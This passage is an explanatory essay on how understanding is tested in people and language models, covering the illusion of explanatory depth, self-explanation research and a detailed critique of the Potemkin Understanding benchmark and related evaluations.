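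This confusion cannot fully explain the original result. Before the first rating, Rozenblit and Keil showed participants a worked example of what deep understanding of a mechanism looks like, so the question was fairly clear. They also found the illusion for natural phenomena such as earthquakes and tides, which people don't operate. The illusion was somewhat larger for devices, though the difference only approached statistical significance, and they concluded that the confusion plays a small part.

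The findings fit together reasonably well if explaining has three effects. It reveals particular gaps in people's understanding, as the comparison with listing suggests. It reminds them that the question is about mechanisms. It also gives them good reason to doubt their understanding of other things, since failing to explain a zipper is evidence about how far to trust their feeling that they understand snow. How much each effect contributes remains open.

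If a student's confidence falls even for subjects they have not tried to explain, the fall is poor evidence of a gap in any one subject. The dispute matters less for a teacher, who can read the explanation and find missing steps in it whether or not the student's confidence changes.

### The same experiment on a model

A researcher could easily repeat this experiment with a language model by asking it to rate its understanding of a cylinder lock from 1 to 7, explain the lock, and then rate its understanding again, but the two ratings would be hard to interpret.

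People lower their ratings largely because they get stuck, and a model seldom gets stuck. It is likely to produce an explanation that looks complete and has many causal links, and people who gave explanations like that tended to lower their ratings only a little. A model's training data also includes many descriptions of the illusion of explanatory depth by psychologists and journalists. If its rating fell from 6 to 5, it might only be repeating the familiar pattern of people becoming humbler after explaining. A reasoning model may also write out an explanation of the lock before giving its first rating, which would leave no rating from before the explanation to compare with later ones.

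A better version would switch off the written reasoning for the first rating and collect the two ratings in separate conversations. It would include control tasks, such as copying out an explanation or listing the parts of a lock. Most importantly, it would score each explanation and add diagnostic questions, so the researcher could compare the ratings with what the model got right. If the model lowered its rating mainly after poor explanations, producing the explanation had given it some information about its own knowledge. If the rating fell by the same amount after good and bad explanations, that would suggest the model was repeating a learned pattern.

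In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to estimate, before answering a question, how likely they were to know the answer. They also had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. Both kinds of estimate helped predict whether the model was right. But the work mostly covered questions with short, checkable answers, and it used models far weaker than today's. A model could be good at judging whether it knows a fact, such as the capital of Mongolia, but bad at judging whether it can explain how a lock works, as people are.

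### Explaining as a way of learning

Psychologists describe two other findings in much the same terms as the illusion of explanatory depth, but these findings concern how producing something affects the person who does it.

The generation effect is a memory finding that people tend to remember a word better when they produce it than when they read it. In a typical experiment, some people read word pairs such as "rapid – fast", while others see "rapid – f" and have to come up with the second word. Bertsch and colleagues (2007) combined 86 studies in a meta-analysis and found an average advantage of 0.40 standard deviations. Results are more mixed for whole texts than for single words, perhaps because a reader who is trying to follow a text already does some of this work. The effect doesn't show that people understand a word better after producing it.

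Self-explanation, in which learners explain material to themselves as they study it, is more closely tied to understanding. In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (1994), Micheline Chi and colleagues gave eighth-grade students a text about the human circulatory system. Fourteen students explained each sentence to themselves after reading it, and ten others read the text twice. Between tests before and after the lesson, scores rose by 32 percentage points for the students who explained and 22 for the others. The advantage was larger on hard questions, which required students to infer answers that the text did not state. Students who explained a lot were also more likely to learn correctly how blood circulates, passing through the heart twice on each round.

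This experiment had only 24 students, and those who explained also spent longer on the material, so it is weak evidence by itself. But Bisra and colleagues (2018) later combined 69 comparisons and found an average benefit of 0.55 standard deviations from prompting learners to explain.

These results make explanations harder to use as a test of understanding, because a student who starts out confused may work the matter out while answering. The test then partly creates the understanding it is supposed to detect. Teachers can be happy about that, since the student understands by the end and will probably still understand next week.

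Explaining can improve a person's understanding, but when a model explains how the heart works, its parameters don't change. The explanation can help the model later in the same conversation, but the model gains nothing from it in a new conversation unless it is given a copy. Developers sometimes train new models on text that older models wrote, which changes only the new models. So evidence that explaining improves people's understanding is not evidence that a model has come to understand more by explaining a great deal.

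### People who can state a law and cannot use it

People in the illusion experiments are unprepared. Hardly anyone has read a textbook chapter on zippers, so they have to write from what they can recall and work out. A physics student after a lecture on Newton's laws can instead repeat the lecturer's words.

Newton's third law holds that when one object pushes on another, the other pushes back equally hard. Many students who know the law by heart still say that when a heavy truck hits a small car, the truck exerts the larger force. The forces are equal, but the car is affected much more because the same force changes the motion of a lighter object more.

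The Force Concept Inventory, which Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer published in 1992, is made up of questions of this kind. It has about thirty multiple-choice questions in everyday language that require hardly any calculation, and the wrong answers reflect beliefs that students commonly hold. Hestenes later reported that nearly 80 percent of students could state Newton's third law at the start of an introductory course, but fewer than 15 percent showed a full understanding of it on the inventory at the end. When Eric Mazur gave the test to students at Harvard, one asked whether to answer the way Mazur had taught them or the way they actually thought about such things.

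Richard Hake (1998) collected results from 62 physics courses with more than 6,500 students. Classes start at different levels, so Hake calculated how much of the possible improvement each class had achieved:

g = (score after − score before) / (100 − score before)

with the scores as class averages in percent. A class that goes from 40 to 54 has gained 14 of a possible 60 points, so its g is 0.23. That was also the average over the 14 courses that relied mainly on lectures and standard problems. In the 48 courses where students regularly discussed and tested their ideas in class, the average was 0.48. Hake did not ask students to recite the laws, so this is indirect evidence about stating and applying. Still, any student who had sat through one of the lecture courses had heard Newton's laws many times, and most of the possible improvement had not happened.

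Mathematics education provides a more direct test. In *Images and Definitions for the Concept of Function* (1989), Shlomo Vinner and Tommy Dreyfus asked students and teachers what a function is and whether certain examples were functions. Under the standard definition, a function assigns to every element of one set exactly one element of another, so a rule that squares every number except zero, and sends zero to some other number, is a function. More than half of those who gave this definition did not rely on it when they judged the examples. They tended to use a mental picture of a typical function, such as a single formula or a smooth curve, and so rejected examples that their own definition allowed.

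People sometimes fail to think of knowledge they could use, which psychologists call inert knowledge. In studies from 1980 and 1983, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave people a puzzle about a patient with a tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue they pass through, while weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About one person in ten finds it unaided. Some participants first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along many roads at once, because a large force on any one road would set off mines. About three in ten of them solved the puzzle. When the experimenter hinted that the story might help, the share rose to roughly three quarters.

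These failures have different remedies. The people who had read about the fortress needed only a hint, which suggests that they had grasped the idea well enough to apply it. A hint to use the third law might not help a student who can recite it but has no clear idea what counts as a pair of forces. A teacher who sees a single wrong answer about a truck would have to ask more questions to tell which failure it is.

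Solving many exercises doesn't guarantee understanding either, so it would be a mistake for teachers to replace explanations with exercises. Eunsook Kim and Sung-Jae Pak (2002) studied 27 Korean university students who had solved an average of about 1,500 physics problems each while preparing for their entrance examinations. Many still had the usual difficulties with basic mechanics concepts, and those who had solved more problems did not have noticeably fewer difficulties.

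## The assumption behind judging understanding from a few answers

To find out whether a student understands what a haiku is, a teacher asks a few questions, even though the student could be wrong about any of the thousands of poems the teacher never mentions. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that a few questions can be enough for people because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so a teacher can choose questions that rule out all of them. They argue that a few questions may not be enough for language models.

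"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats a concept as a rule for sorting strings of text. For the concept of a haiku, the strings include poems and proposed definitions. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that labels each string 1 for valid or 0 for invalid. Only one interpretation, f\*, is correct. The set F_h contains every interpretation a person might have, including every misunderstanding, and F_l contains every interpretation a language model might have.

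A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that, for every interpretation f in F_h,

if f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S, then f = f\*

A person who answers every keystone question correctly must understand the whole concept correctly. "Minimal" means that leaving out any question would let some misunderstanding go undetected.

### Choosing questions about haiku

Suppose the correct rule for a haiku, f\*, is three lines of five, seven and five syllables. (This is a simplification, since many poets who write haiku in English ignore the count.) In an example from Mancoridis and colleagues, someone believes the pattern is 5-8-5. Every haiku this person writes will be wrong in the same way, with one syllable too many in the middle line. Other students might think that any three lines will do, or that only the total of 17 syllables matters. The table shows how each of them would judge three poems.

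| Interpretation | 5-7-5 poem | 5-8-5 poem | 6-6-5 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lines of 5-8-5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Any three lines | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Any three lines with 17 syllables | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the first three rows were the only human interpretations, the 5-8-5 poem would be a keystone by itself, because only a student with the correct rule would reject it. But a student who only checks for 17 syllables in total also rejects it, since it has 18. Once the teacher has met this student, the keystone must also include the 6-6-5 poem.

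Whether a set of questions is a keystone therefore depends on which mistakes are possible. Mathematicians who study teaching have a similar notion, the teaching set, a set of examples that uniquely identifies a concept within a given class. If a student could be right about every poem except one, and the exception could be any poem, each question would rule out only one possible misunderstanding, and the teacher would have to ask about every poem. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) reports that in some infinite classes, no concept has a finite teaching set. A short test can establish understanding only if the people taking it don't make such arbitrary mistakes.

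### How regular human mistakes are

Mancoridis and colleagues don't explain how to prove that a set of questions is a keystone. A proof would need a complete list of the ways people misunderstand the concept, which nobody has. Teachers know the mistakes their past students made, but future students may make new ones.

Human mistakes are also less regular than the haiku example suggests. Some children learning subtraction always take the smaller digit from the larger, so they write that 52 − 17 = 45. Programmers have tried to build software that diagnoses consistent errors like this, but *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) reports that such programs failed for about half the children.

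LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar figure in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*. They studied puzzles in which people see a few pairs of coloured grids, work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. A language model proposed small changes to a program for the correct rule, and the researchers kept a changed program only if it reproduced a person's wrong answer exactly. They found such a program for 49 percent of the wrong answers they analysed. The other answers may follow rules that the search missed, and a matching program isn't necessarily the rule the person had in mind.

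A teacher can use a keystone without proving that it is one. The claim that certain questions form a keystone is a hypothesis about people, and researchers can try to refute it by giving the questions to many people and then testing those who pass much more thoroughly. If someone who passed makes basic mistakes, the questions were not a keystone, and the researchers know what kind of question to add.

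Someone who has memorised a definition can pass a short test without understanding the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues use a correct definition as the keystone in their main experiment, on the grounds that people who can clearly define a haiku have understood it. But many of the students and teachers whom Vinner and Dreyfus studied defined a function correctly and then misjudged examples, so the definition alone is not a keystone for the concept of a function.

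Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a keystone may need several questions. For example, a student who can state the quadratic formula might also have to apply it a few times to convince anyone that they understand it. This makes the framework more defensible, but it weakens the claim that no human would define a concept and then misuse it the way a model does. To establish that claim, someone would have to give people the same questions.

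### Using the same questions on a model

Developers often test models on exams written for people, such as the Advanced Placement exams that American high-school students take for college credit. If the possible interpretations of a concept are the same for models as for people (F_l = F_h), a keystone for people is also a valid test of models, because any model that passes must have the correct interpretation. This condition is stronger than necessary. Even if models misunderstood haiku in ways no person ever has, the test would still work as long as each of those misunderstandings led to a wrong answer on at least one keystone question.

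Mancoridis and colleagues say that a model has potemkin understanding, named after the sham Potemkin villages, if it answers the whole keystone correctly but has the wrong interpretation. Each case it gets wrong is a potemkin. For example, a model might define the haiku perfectly, reject the 5-8-5 and 6-6-5 poems, and then accept a four-line poem because it mentions cherry blossom. The teacher had no reason to ask about four-line poems, because every student who passed the other questions also got four-line poems right.

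A single potemkin proves only that this keystone fails for this model. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude more broadly that keystones are invalid tests of understanding in language models, but another model might pass the same keystone and understand the concept, or a larger keystone might reveal the first model's mistake. They tried larger keystones in a simulation, requiring a model to define a concept and also classify several examples correctly. They then counted the concept as understood if the model answered ten further questions correctly. Larger keystones helped only modestly with models from around the start of 2025. But ten out of ten is a demanding standard. A model that was right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, would meet it only about 35 percent of the time.

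The usual way to test a machine-learning system relies on a weaker assumption. Researchers hold back some questions during training and test the model on them. If it scores 95 percent on a random sample of Advanced Placement questions, they can expect it to score about 95 percent on another random sample from the same source. This holds even if the model has potemkins or understands nothing. But the score only supports conclusions about questions of the same kind. Mancoridis and colleagues note that nobody credits a program with understanding vision just because it classifies X-rays well. To conclude from exam results that a model could tutor a struggling student, researchers must also assume that it has no potemkins.

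People often use a model's answer to one question to judge how well it will answer others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples in which someone estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise the estimate. With most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, they followed consistent patterns, but these did not match well how the largest models of the time performed. Where mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse in use than a weaker one, because people were overconfident about what else it could do.

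### Whether models make human mistakes

Models and people make some of the same mistakes. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When the smallest model answered incorrectly, it chose the students' most common wrong option 51.6 percent of the time. The largest model did so 59.3 percent of the time. Choosing among the wrong options at random would give 33 percent.

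LeGris and colleagues also gave their grid puzzles to two reasoning models, which made the same kinds of mistakes as people. The models, like people, tended to settle on rules that were too simple or that fitted only some of the examples. In one puzzle, the solver has to colour the least common shape red. Many people instead coloured the rightmost shape, which is correct in the first two examples but not in the third. Mistaking which feature matters was the most common kind of error for both people and models.

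But different puzzles were hard for people and for models. The correlation between people's success rates on the puzzles and each model's was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between the models. The researchers ran one of the models at three levels of reasoning effort. The most capable models now solve nearly all of these puzzles, so we can learn little about them from this comparison. *CogBattery* (2026), which compares models with people on 13 kinds of psychological task, also found that models can show the same overall effects as people while making different errors.

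Even a large overlap between human and model mistakes would not make human keystones safe to use on models. A keystone fails when a model can pass it despite misunderstanding the concept, and the misunderstandings that allow this could be rare and unusual. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) makes a related argument about psychological tests. Psychologists calibrate a test on a particular human population, and a language model does not belong to that population, so they would have to validate the test again before interpreting the model's score.

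### The argument in probabilities

A keystone question set is one that nobody without understanding can pass. Most real tests let some people through, so it helps to ask how much a correct definition should change a teacher's mind. By Bayes' rule,

P(understands | correct definition) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

where p is the probability of understanding before the teacher hears the definition, a is the probability that someone who understands gives a correct one, and b is the probability that someone who does not understand gives one anyway.

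To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the teacher thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a student understands. If 90 percent of students who understand would define the haiku correctly, and 10 percent of the others would, a correct definition raises the probability to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90 percent. Now suppose the teacher also starts at 50 percent for a model, which would give the correct definition 95 percent of the time if it understood and 90 percent of the time if it did not. A correct definition then raises the probability only to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.45), or about 51 percent. A wrong definition would be stronger evidence, since it would lower the probability to about 33 percent.

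In the same calculation, if 30 percent of students who did not understand had memorised the definition, a correct answer would still raise the probability that a student understands from 50 to 75 percent. The argument holds even if people sometimes recite, as long as they do so less readily than models.

Preparation increases b, for example when a student has seen the definition on last night's homework sheet. The definition appears so often in a language model's training data that the model could reproduce it without being able to count the syllables in an unfamiliar poem, so b is close to a.

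To make explanations informative again, the teacher has to ask for ones that a system without understanding would probably get wrong. The teacher could invent a verse form that morning and ask the model to explain why a particular poem breaks its rules. The teacher could also ask a follow-up question, such as what happens to a haiku if its second line loses a syllable and its third line gains one. It still has 17 syllables, but it no longer fits the pattern. Suppose that, among models that have defined the haiku correctly, 80 percent of those that understand and 20 percent of those that don't would answer the follow-up well. A good answer would then raise the probability that the model understands from 51 to about 81 percent. Asking the original question in slightly different words would add much less evidence, because a model that answered correctly once by luck or memory would probably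 do so again.

### Degrees of understanding

In the framework as Mancoridis and colleagues state it, any interpretation that differs from f\* is a misunderstanding. A poet who counts "fire" as two syllables when f\* counts it as one has misunderstood haiku, and so has someone who doesn't think a haiku is a poem. Queloz and Beckmann, however, say understanding can be more or less deep. They count patterned mistakes as a sign of understanding, so by their standard the student who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables understands quite a lot about haiku.

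The framework can accommodate degrees if researchers choose a range of questions that matter and measure how often an interpretation gives the right answer:

agreement(f) = P(f(x) = f\*(x))

where x is drawn at random from those questions. The choice matters, because most texts are not haiku and a system that rejected everything would agree with f\* almost all the time. A sensible choice might be half haiku and half near misses. A set of questions would then be good enough for a population if everyone in it who passed had an agreement of at least, say, 95 percent. A model that passed but fell well below that level would show that the test did not work for it, so the argument about people and models still holds.

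Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, propose a way to test for understanding without keystones. They sample questions at random from a subject and score each answer from 0 to 1. To count as understanding the subject, a person or model must average above a passing grade, such as 0.7, and almost never give a ridiculous answer (one that scores 0). The test allows ordinary mistakes, and "I don't know" is sometimes a good answer.

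Testing for ridiculous answers takes many questions. If none of n answers is ridiculous, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/n. A thousand good answers are therefore too few to show that a model gives ridiculous answers less than once in 2,000 questions, but 10,000 are enough. Leyton-Brown and Shoham estimate that paying people to grade that many answers would cost at least 100,000 dollars.

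They suggest using explanations to reduce the number of questions needed. Suppose half the questions are about multiplication and a model's explanation describes the procedure it uses to multiply. The tester can work out how well that procedure does on all the multiplication questions and spend the remaining effort on the other half. In their example, this reduces the number by a factor of two to four.

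Leyton-Brown and Shoham acknowledge that accepting an explanation in place of further questions depends on two assumptions. The model must have used the procedure it describes, and it must apply that procedure reliably to every question the procedure covers. Potemkins violate the second assumption, because the model states a rule correctly and then gets wrong a case that the rule covers. Mancoridis and colleagues found many such cases in the models they tested, so a tester would have to check that a model follows its own explanations before relying on one.

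## Models that define a concept correctly and misuse it

In 2025, Mancoridis and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o what an ABAB rhyme scheme is. It answered correctly that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then gave it a four-line poem missing the last word of its third line. The missing word had to rhyme with "out", the last word of the first line, but GPT-4o chose "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it answered no.

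A person who fills in "soft" has usually misunderstood either the rhyme scheme or the sounds, but GPT-4o's other two answers make both unlikely. "Soft" sounds a little like "frost" and "lost", which end the second and fourth lines, so a habit of echoing nearby words may have overridden the definition. One poem is weak evidence of how often models do this, so Mancoridis and colleagues built a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing models, to measure it.

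### Thirty-two concepts and four tasks

The benchmark covers 12 literary techniques, such as the haiku and the slant rhyme (a near rhyme), and nine concepts from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. It also covers 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy (continuing something only because of what one has already put into it). The seven models, released in 2024 or early 2025, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Only DeepSeek-R1 was a reasoning model.

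Each model first defined all 32 concepts, and the researchers graded the definitions themselves. The grading was fairly strict. A definition of the Shakespearean sonnet, for example, had to give the full rhyme scheme and mention iambic pentameter. Of the 224 definitions, 211 (94.2 percent) were correct.

The other three tasks required the models to use the concepts. In classification, a model judged whether an example was an instance of the concept. In generation, it wrote an instance that met extra conditions, such as a haiku about friendship that contains the word "shield". In editing, it turned an example into an instance or a non-instance, for example by filling a gap in a haiku. The table shows how many answers the researchers collected for each task and who decided what was correct.

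| Task | Literary techniques | Game theory | Psychological biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 840, on the researchers' own examples and recent competition poems | 630, on examples by economics PhD students | 560, on Reddit posts that psychologists labelled |
| Generate | 84, graded by the researchers | 63, graded by a program | 77, graded by psychologists |
| Edit | 84, graded by the researchers | 630, graded by a program | 77, graded by psychologists |

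### From potemkin rates to error rates

The potemkin rate counts wrong answers only where the model had defined the concept correctly. It was 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing. These figures are not directly comparable, because the researchers doubled the classification errors:

potemkin rate for classification = 2 × share of wrong answers

The models misclassified about 27 percent of the examples and got 40 percent of the generation and editing tasks wrong. Classification had the highest potemkin rate but the lowest share of errors.

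Doubling the error rate is a reasonable correction for guessing, though it has led some readers to suspect that the researchers wanted bigger numbers. If a model can reliably answer 45 percent of yes-or-no questions and guesses on the rest, it will get half of its guesses wrong, or 27.5 percent of all the questions. Doubling this gives the 55 percent it guessed on. The correction assumes that the model guesses whenever it can't reliably answer, so it doesn't work well if the model has a consistent misconception or if some answers in the key are wrong.

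One critic halved all three columns to recover the raw error rates, but Mancoridis and colleagues state that they doubled only the classification column. Their detailed results confirm this. GPT-4o has a rate of 0.78 for generating game theory examples. It wrote one example for each of nine concepts, so seven of the nine were wrong, whereas halving the rate would give three and a half. Gemini has a rate of 1.00 on the same task with a standard error of zero, which is possible only if every answer was wrong. The critic's figures of about 20 percent for generation and editing are therefore half what they should be.

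The version of the paper in the proceedings of ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives an overall classification rate of 0.44. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the first preprint and the detailed results in the published version both give 0.55. The scores for the seven models are also the same in both versions, and the lowest is 0.47, so their average cannot be 0.44.

### Where the models went wrong

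The rates differ widely between subjects. The next table gives the share of wrong answers in each subject, averaged over the seven models, with the doubling removed.

| | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

In game theory, models were much better at recognising examples than at writing them, but with psychological biases they were better at writing them. If the errors came mainly from a general inability to use concepts they can define, we would expect a more even pattern. The tasks probably explain much of the difference.

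The game theory requests were hard for reasons that have little to do with the definitions. One asked for a game in which the first player's equilibrium strategy is to choose action A 30 percent of the time and action B 70 percent. Building such a game requires choosing the second player's payoffs so that this mixture leaves the second player indifferent between their own actions. That takes some algebra, and a student could define the equilibrium perfectly and still get the algebra wrong.

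At least one kind of request was impossible to satisfy. In a symmetric game, two players who choose the same action receive the same payoff, so some numbers must appear twice. But with probability one half, the researchers' program added the condition that no number could appear twice in the table, counting both players' payoffs. This could have affected at most seven of the 224 generated examples, so it hardly changes the overall rate, but it shows that a wrong answer on this benchmark need not come from a misunderstanding.

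The classification task in game theory avoids these problems, because the model only has to judge a finished example. DeepSeek-R1 got 9 percent of these wrong, and the other models got between 18 and 27 percent wrong. The models still clearly failed to use concepts they had defined, but much less dramatically than a rate of 0.71 suggests. The overall editing rate also depends heavily on game theory, whose nine concepts account for 630 of the 791 edits.

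### Reddit posts as test items

For the psychological biases, the researchers took 40 posts from r/AmIOverreacting, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each writer showed a particular bias, and the majority decided. In one post, a 19-year-old worries about a girlfriend who is very private and never lets him see her phone. The psychologists had to decide whether he showed naive cynicism, the assumption that other people are more selfish than they are. The answer depends partly on what the girlfriend was doing, but the post gives only his side.

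Mancoridis and colleagues don't report how often the psychologists agreed with each other. If each psychologist were right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be wrong about 10 percent of the time, and a model that judged every post correctly would still have a potemkin rate of 0.21. DeepSeek-R1, the best model at classifying game theory examples, got 41 percent of the Reddit judgements wrong, tied with Qwen2-VL for the worst result. This may be because the posts have no clear right answer, but R1 could also be poor at reading people.

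However, the posts resemble what users bring to a chatbot, and they don't come with textbook answers that a model could have memorised. Leaving them out also makes little difference, as the models still misclassified about a quarter of the literary and game theory examples.

### The missing comparison with people

Mancoridis and colleagues did not test people on the tasks. They answered the objection that people might fail too with examples of mistakes that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make. In one, GPT-4o had to complete the first line of a haiku, which ended in "man", and offered "Old", making a line of two syllables instead of five. In another, Llama 3.3 had to make a symmetric game asymmetric, but its version was still symmetric.

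These examples are persuasive, but the researchers chose them for that reason. The best-known ones are also not among the 32 concepts, so they don't count toward the potemkin rates. These include the ABAB scheme and a case in which GPT-4o stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third, then proposed a triangle with sides of 7, 4 and 2.

One example, which is in the published version but not the first preprint, is open to dispute. A model had to add a line to a post to illustrate the spotlight effect, the tendency to overestimate how much other people notice you. In the model's line, the writer admits to feeling that everyone is watching them but knows this probably isn't true. The researchers marked this wrong, presumably because someone who knows the truth isn't overestimating anything. But many people would describe the spotlight effect this way.

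People would also make errors on these tasks. Many of Vinner and Dreyfus's participants could define a function but still misjudged examples. People who can define a slant rhyme would probably do better than those participants, and people who can define a Nash equilibrium might do worse. Without testing people on the same tasks, we can't say how much of the models' 27 percent is peculiar to models.

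The models defined these concepts almost perfectly but made many mistakes when using them, so their definitions were a poor guide to how well they would do on the other tasks. This finding doesn't depend on a comparison with people.

### Asking more questions before trusting the answer

A fair teacher wouldn't rely on a definition alone. In the published version, Mancoridis and colleagues say we would trust someone who could define a haiku and also give a few examples. The first preprint mentions only the definition. The main benchmark uses only the definition in both versions. In the simulation with larger keystones, a model also had to classify up to four examples correctly before answering the ten further questions.

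Models got all ten right for 19 percent of the concepts with the definition alone, and for 40 percent with four extra questions.

An invented example shows how much a standard of ten out of ten can hide. Suppose a model is right 95 percent of the time on 30 percent of the concepts, and 65 percent of the time on the rest. Among the concepts it defined correctly, it would get ten out of ten on 19 percent. Among those on which it also answered four extra questions correctly, it would get ten out of ten on 40 percent. Both results match the published figures, and the model's average accuracy of 74 percent is close to the real average of about 73 percent.

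In this invented case, the four questions work rather well. The model handles 30 percent of all the concepts it has defined well, but that share rises to 66 percent among the concepts that pass all four questions. The published figure looks low mainly because even when the model answers questions about a concept correctly 95 percent of the time, it has a 40 percent chance of failing the ten-question standard. Other combinations of accuracies would also fit the results, so this case doesn't prove that longer tests work for models, but the results don't show that they fail either.

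### Models judging their own examples

A model that misuses a concept might have a consistent but wrong idea of it, like the student who writes 5-8-5 haiku, or it might have no stable idea of it at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model to write five instances and five non-instances of every concept. In a separate conversation, they asked the model whether each example was an instance. For example, a model might offer "time" and "mine" as a slant rhyme and then deny that they are one.

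The incoherence score is twice the share of examples on which the two answers disagree. This test added two small reasoning models from OpenAI, o1-mini and o3-mini. The average over the nine models was 0.22, so they disagreed with themselves about 11 percent of the time. The differences were large, from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.61 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.64 for GPT-4o. (The published version differs from the preprint by 0.01 for several models.)

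A low score doesn't mean that a model is right, since the student with the 5-8-5 haiku would score a perfect zero. A high score is also hard to interpret, because the mistake may lie in writing the example or in judging it. On game theory, Claude contradicted itself 52 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Yet when it wrote game theory examples under extra conditions, it got only 22 percent wrong, the best result of the seven models. That suggests it mainly had trouble judging examples or handling the request for a non-instance.

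Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that incoherence, as well as wrong ideas, leads models to misuse concepts they can define. This seems likely for GPT-4o and Claude. It is less clear for DeepSeek-R1, which contradicted itself on only 2 percent of the examples it wrote but misclassified 24 percent of the benchmark's. R1 may have had stable but wrong ideas. A simpler explanation for the gap is that models write textbook examples when free to choose, and these are easy to judge.

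### Does the automated test give a lower bound?

Grading by hand is slow, so Mancoridis and colleagues also designed a procedure that needs no human graders. It starts with questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of school and university subjects. When a model answers one correctly, it writes five new questions about the same concept, answers them, and then writes a second version of each answer that contains a subtle error. The same model then grades both versions without being told which is which. Each original answer it rejects and each altered answer it accepts counts as a potemkin.

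The average rate was 0.62, again after doubling, so 31 percent of the grades were not the expected ones. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that if a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade was wrong, and a model that understood the concept would have got both right. The procedure also misses cases where a wrong answer receives a good grade, so they call the measured rate a lower bound on the true potemkin rate.

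The first part of the argument holds in some cases. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a question about how two people are related if the grandfather of one person's father was the brother of the grandfather of the other person's mother. It correctly answered that they are third cousins, then marked that answer wrong. At least one of these steps involved a mistake about cousins.

But the argument works only if every unexpected grade reveals a misunderstanding, and such grades can have several other causes. A model asked to introduce an error may fail to do so, for instance by changing an answer's wording but not its substance. It is then right to accept the answer, but the procedure counts this as a potemkin. A model that understood everything but failed to introduce an error in one answer out of five would have a potemkin rate of 0.20.

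The instructions also allowed the grader to accept an answer only if everything in it, including the reasoning, was completely correct, so a strict grader could reject a good answer because of a loose phrase. A model may also write an ambiguous question and read it differently the second time. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give the same answer two different grades.

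Because each original answer has one altered version, the score has a simple form:

potemkin rate = share of original answers rejected + share of altered answers accepted

A model that gave only correct answers but approved of everything it saw would have a rate of 1, the same as a model that guessed. The average of 0.62 could therefore mean that models rejected 62 percent of their own answers, that they accepted every original answer and overlooked 62 percent of the subtle errors, or some mix of the two. Overlooking subtle errors is a weakness in a grader, but teachers grading many essays do it too, and people don't conclude from this that the teachers don't understand the subject.

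So 0.62 is better read as a measure of how often some step in this chain of requests fails. It isn't a lower bound on misunderstanding. The true rate of misunderstanding could be higher, because the procedure misses wrong answers that the model approves, or lower, because it counts other kinds of failure. A single correct answer to a four-option question is also weak evidence of understanding to start from, since a quarter of blind guesses would pass.

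This also helps to explain the odd results for o3-mini, which scored 0.03 for incoherence and 0.66 on the automated test. In the incoherence test, it judged examples it had written itself, and it was free to make the non-instances obviously wrong. In the automated test, it had to find errors that it had deliberately hidden. A model can be excellent at the first task and mediocre at the second with the same understanding of the concept.

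If both tests measured the same thing, models that did badly on one would tend to do badly on the other, but the correlation between the two scores across the nine models is about −0.5. Claude, for example, has the second-highest incoherence score and the lowest rate on the automated test. Nine models are too few to establish a negative relationship, but there is no sign of a positive one.

### Questions drawn from a model's own explanation

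In the potemkin benchmark, models write definitions of a sentence or two. *Explain-Query-Test* (Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro, 2025) used long explanations instead. A model first explained a topic in detail, including its background, principles and applications. It then wrote multiple-choice questions and an answer key based on its explanation. Finally, it answered the questions without seeing the explanation. The test covered 20 concepts from each of the 14 categories of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, with 20 questions per concept, including paraphrases.

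All five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the early reasoning model o1-preview, could write fluent explanations. But they did worse on questions they wrote themselves than on the original MMLU-Pro questions. The drop was large in biology and psychology, where their original scores were high, and smaller in law and engineering. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro conclude that models can explain more than they comprehend.

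The two sets of questions were not equally hard, however. An MMLU-Pro question has one correct option, while the models' own questions could have several. In a sample question about graph theory, GPT-4o correctly picked out the five true statements from a list of ten. There are 1,024 ways to mark ten statements as true or false, so one doubtful statement can easily make the whole answer wrong. The model also wrote the answer key, and nobody checked it. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro note that a low score can come from a poor explanation, a badly written question or a failure to reason.

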